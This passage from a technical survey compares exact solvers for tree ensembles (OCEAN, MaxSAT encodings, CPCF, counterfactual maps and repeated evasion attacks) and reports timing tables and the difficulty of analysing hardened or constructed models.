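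The greater distance to the nearest flipping input may explain this. A solver has to rule out every smaller change, and there are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels out of 784, but about 10^51 ways to choose 28. The hardened model also had deeper trees, because it needed a depth of 6 to reach an acceptable error rate, so the experiment does not separate the effect of hardening from that of depth.

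Since the solver did not finish, Kantchelian and colleagues started it from the greedy method's answer and reported the best input it found within an hour. By this measure, the hardened model took more changed pixels to fool than any other model they tested. A closer flipping input may still exist, so this is weaker evidence than the exact results for the ordinary boosted model. When distance was measured by the sum of the changes, the Euclidean distance or the largest single change, the inputs found for the hardened model were closer than the proven minimum for the ordinary one. This comparison holds even if still closer inputs exist. Hardening against changes to a few pixels had made the model more sensitive to small changes spread over many pixels.

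### OCEAN

Later integer programs used fewer 0/1 variables, because solvers branch on these. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) introduced OCEAN, which uses one 0/1 variable per level of each tree. An input passes through at most one node at each level, so one variable can record whether it goes left or right there. Five 0/1 variables therefore select one of the 32 leaves of a full tree of depth 5, whereas earlier programs had a 0/1 variable for every leaf. The variables for nodes and leaves may take fractional values, but Parmentier and Vidal prove that the constraints force them to 0 or 1 once the level variables are fixed.

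OCEAN also handles numerical features without 0/1 variables for their thresholds. It can restrict the answer to plausible inputs using an isolation forest, a set of random trees in which unusual inputs tend to reach a leaf after few tests. Parmentier and Vidal reported exact answers within a few seconds on datasets with more than fifty features and ensembles of hundreds of trees.

### SAT and MaxSAT encodings

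A SAT solver looks for values that make every clause of a logical formula true. To use one on an ensemble, a program translates the trees into a formula, the reverse of the translation in the hardness proofs. For a majority vote, some clauses encode which tests lead to which vote, and others count the votes. To check whether {a} fixes the output at 0000 in the three-tree example, the program adds the clauses "a is 0" and "at least two trees vote yes". The solver reports that no solution exists, so {a} fixes the output.

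Weighted sums are harder to encode, because logical clauses are poorly suited to adding decimal numbers. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, published in March 2026 by Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, uses a single MaxSAT encoding for majority votes, forests with weighted votes and boosted trees. In MaxSAT, some clauses must hold, and the solver maximizes the total weight of the others that it satisfies. Here the clauses that describe paths must hold, and the leaf values serve as weights, so the solver finds the largest possible lead of a rival class over the predicted class. If that lead is negative for every rival, the features held constant fix the output.

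Izza and colleagues give a boosted model of iris species with two trees per class. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4 cm, the class "setosa" gets a total of 0.72284. If only the petal length is held fixed, and the other features can vary, "versicolor" can reach at most 0.64125 and "virginica" stays at −0.41645. "Setosa" still leads by at least 0.08159, so the petal length alone fixes the output.

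Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes one such check per feature, and each check may involve several rival classes. Solver calls are nearly identical, so the program keeps the solver running and reuses conflicts found in earlier calls. It also stops before finding the exact maximum if a partial result already shows which class wins. Izza and colleagues report that their approach often outperforms solvers that combine logic with arithmetic on the realistic models they tested. They add that the encoding remains manageable because the trees in such models are only three to eight levels deep.

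This program decides whether a set fixes the output, which is a different task from finding the smallest change. Ignatiev and colleagues extended an earlier version for boosted trees to list all the smallest flipping sets, with a limit of five minutes per explanation. A 2025 encoding by Raevskaya and Lehtonen finds the smallest change directly for majority votes. It requires the wanted output and puts the weights on keeping features unchanged. At 0000 in the example, the weighted clauses are "a is 0", "b is 0", "c is 0" and "d is 0", each with weight 1. The solver must violate at least two of them to get a yes.

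### Constraint programming and a comparison on ten datasets

A constraint-programming solver gives each variable a list of possible values and deletes values that can no longer occur in a solution. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPCF, a program that applies this method to tree ensembles. CPCF represents each numerical feature as a single variable that records which interval the feature's value lies in, so a feature with 50 thresholds needs one variable with 51 possible values instead of 50 linked 0/1 variables. When the solver chooses a leaf, it deletes all values that contradict the leaf's path, which in turn rules out leaves in other trees. If the solver chooses the yes-leaf of Tree 2 in the example, c must be 0, and only one leaf of Tree 3 remains.

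Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF with OCEAN, MACE (a 2020 method that solves the problem as a series of satisfiability questions) and the 2025 MaxSAT encoding, which they extended to weighted votes for the comparison. The ten datasets had between 210 and 45,222 examples and at most 59 features after encoding. Most tests used 100 trees of depth 5, while others varied the depth from 3 to 8 or the number of trees from 10 to 500. For each dataset and setting, they searched for 250 closest flipping inputs, with a limit of 900 seconds each. They measured distance as the sum of the changes.

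For forests that take a majority vote, MaxSAT solved the most cases in the shortest time, because its encoding only has to count votes. With weighted votes, its formulas became much larger and it was no longer efficient. CPCF did best on weighted-vote forests and boosted trees, and it slowed down less than OCEAN as trees were added or deepened. MACE was the fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons. With 100 trees of depth 5, both CPCF and OCEAN solved more than 99% of the cases.

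The table gives the median time per flipping input for forests with weighted votes, on six of the ten datasets. The last two columns are for runs where the input also had to be plausible according to an isolation forest.

| Dataset | Features before encoding | CPCF | OCEAN | CPCF, plausible | OCEAN, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30, of which 13 Boolean | 1.4 s | 5.8 s | 9.5 s | 25.8 s |
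| COMPAS | 5, of which 3 Boolean | 2.0 s | 12.0 s | 17.8 s | 48.4 s |
| Phishing | 30, of which 22 Boolean | 2.1 s | 6.8 s | 9.3 s | 28.0 s |
| Adult | 11, of which 2 Boolean | 4.6 s | 10.3 s | 10.9 s | 27.0 s |
| Online news | 47, of which 2 Boolean | 6.3 s | 41.9 s | 21.6 s | 132.5 s |
| Spambase | 57, none Boolean | 11.6 s | 61.9 s | 43.4 s | 106.7 s |

The datasets with many Boolean features were among the quickest, and the one with 57 numerical features was the slowest. Numerical features usually have many thresholds, and each threshold adds a choice for the solver.

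CPCF leads OCEAN partly because it sets up the problem faster. These times include both setup and solving, and when Khouna and colleagues counted only solver time, the two programs were very close. Earlier papers usually reported solver time alone, so their figures look better than these.

CPCF and OCEAN also have the advantage that, when time runs out, they still provide the best flipping input found so far and a lower bound on the distance, so the user knows how much closer an optimal one could be. CPCF generally found good inputs earlier in the search.

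CPCF rounds leaf scores to nine decimal places so that it can work with whole numbers. Khouna and colleagues argue that the rounding errors are smaller than the precision of the models' own scores. Anyone can check a returned input by running the original ensemble on it. The claim that no closer input qualifies holds for the rounded scores and is harder to check.

### Precomputing the regions of a forest

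A tree ensemble divides the inputs into boxes with a single output each, so the closest input that changes the output lies in the nearest box with a different output. A 2021 method by Pierre Blanchart searched these boxes exactly, but it built a new search tree for every input. In February 2026, *Counterfactual Maps* by Khouna, Ferry and Vidal showed how to compute the boxes once and reuse them, so a bank that has to explain thousands of decisions made by one model need not solve every case from scratch.

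The program converts the forest into a complete list of boxes, merging neighbouring regions where it can, and then sorts the boxes of each class into an index that encloses groups of boxes in larger ones. The distance from x to a larger box is never more than the distance to any box inside it. The search opens the nearest group first and stops when every unopened group is at least as far from x as the closest box found. On a breast-cancer dataset, it visited about 2,700 of the index's 2.5 million nodes per query.

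The experiments covered five datasets and forests of 5 to 100 trees with depths from 2 to 7. The program answered 1,000 queries for each forest. The table shows the results for forests of 100 trees of depth 5.

| Dataset | Features after encoding | Preprocessing | 1,000 queries | 1,000 queries with OCEAN | Size of index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 13 Boolean | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | 619 s | 0.02 MB |
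| FICO | 23 Boolean | 0.9 s | 17.6 s | 1,273 s | 5 MB |
| Seeds | 7 numerical | 120 s | 8.5 s | 5,069 s | 1.1 GB |
| Breast cancer | 9 ordinal | 557 s | 45 s | 1,143 s | 1.8 GB |
| Diabetes | 8 numerical | 468 s | 32 s | 42,983 s | 3.2 GB |

Whether preprocessing saves time depends on the number of queries. On the diabetes data, OCEAN needed about 43 seconds per query, so the map saved time after 11 queries. On the breast-cancer data, it took about 500 queries. If the alternative solver is faster, the map needs more queries to save time. On the seeds data, CPCF's median time was 1.6 seconds in the other 2026 study, compared with about 5 seconds per query for OCEAN here. Measured against CPCF, the map would save time after roughly 75 queries instead of 24, though the two studies used different machines.

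The two Boolean datasets look very easy to solve, but they also have few possible inputs. Thirteen Boolean features allow only 8,192 inputs and 23 allow about 8.4 million, so a program could feasibly run the forest on every input in either case. These results give little evidence of how the solvers would perform on a forest with 200 Boolean features.

The number of boxes can grow exponentially, and with eight numerical features and 100 trees the index already took more than 3 GB. Extracting the boxes is the main bottleneck, which Khouna and colleagues say limits the method on large problems. An extraction method that is always fast is unlikely to exist, because finding a flipping input is easy once the boxes are listed, so fast extraction would also make the original hard problem easy.

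The map gives the true minimum for each query, so the same experiment shows how far path-based methods fall short. Every query had an input that flipped the prediction, but with 100 trees of depth 5, feature tweaking failed to find one for 41% of the COMPAS queries, 63% of the FICO queries and 93% of the breast-cancer queries. On the breast-cancer data, the failure rate was 69% with five trees and rose with the number of trees, probably because a single path then determines a smaller share of the votes.

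When feature tweaking succeeded on the two Boolean datasets, its answers were on average as close as the optimum, to the precision reported. This would be expected if it mostly succeeds where one or two changes are enough. LIRE, which searches only regions that contain data, always returned an answer, but its answers were on average 1.1 to 3.4 times as far away as the optimum.

### Repeated attacks on one model

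Testing a model's robustness may require attacking every example in a dataset. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) use the fact that attacks on one ensemble tend to change the same small set of features. Their method identifies these features and concentrates the search on them by holding the others at their present values. This removes many branches from the trees, so each search has fewer leaves to combine. Unlike a map, the method doesn't require a list of all regions.

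The restricted search can miss flipping inputs. Suppose that earlier attacks on the three-tree example mostly changed a and b. From 0000, changing only these two features can reach 1100, which gives a yes. From 0110, no change to a and b gives a yes, but changing a and c does. A failed restricted search therefore doesn't rule out a flipping input, and being certain requires another search with all features free. When the restricted search succeeds, the input it finds may not be the closest one.

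### Larger, hardened and constructed ensembles

The 2026 comparisons used at most 500 trees of depth 5 or 100 trees of depth 8, with no more than 59 features after encoding. The 2016 model had twice as many trees and 784 features, but it was trained for a single task with two easily separated classes. These results do not show how solving time grows for models with both thousands of deep trees and hundreds of features. The fastest method also changed with the voting rule and feature types, so extrapolating from one solver's times would be risky.

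The two 2026 comparisons used forests and boosted trees from standard training software and included no hardened models. The model left unsolved in 2016 is therefore still the main evidence here that hardened models can be difficult for exact solvers. Solvers and computers have improved since then, and a current program might finish that case. But hardening aims to push flipping inputs further away, which tends to leave an exact solver more to rule out. Proofs could therefore become harder to obtain as a model becomes more robust.

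An ensemble built by hand can be hard to analyse without being large. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.3 clauses per variable are a standard source of hard problems for SAT solvers. With 1,000 variables, such a formula has about 4,300 clauses, and its clause trees have about 17,200 leaves, close to the 16,000 in a forest of 500 full trees of depth 5. If the formula has no solution, proving that the ensemble never outputs yes means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable, which is generally out of reach for random formulas of this size. The number and depth of the trees are therefore not enough to tell whether an ensemble from an unknown source will be easy to analyse.
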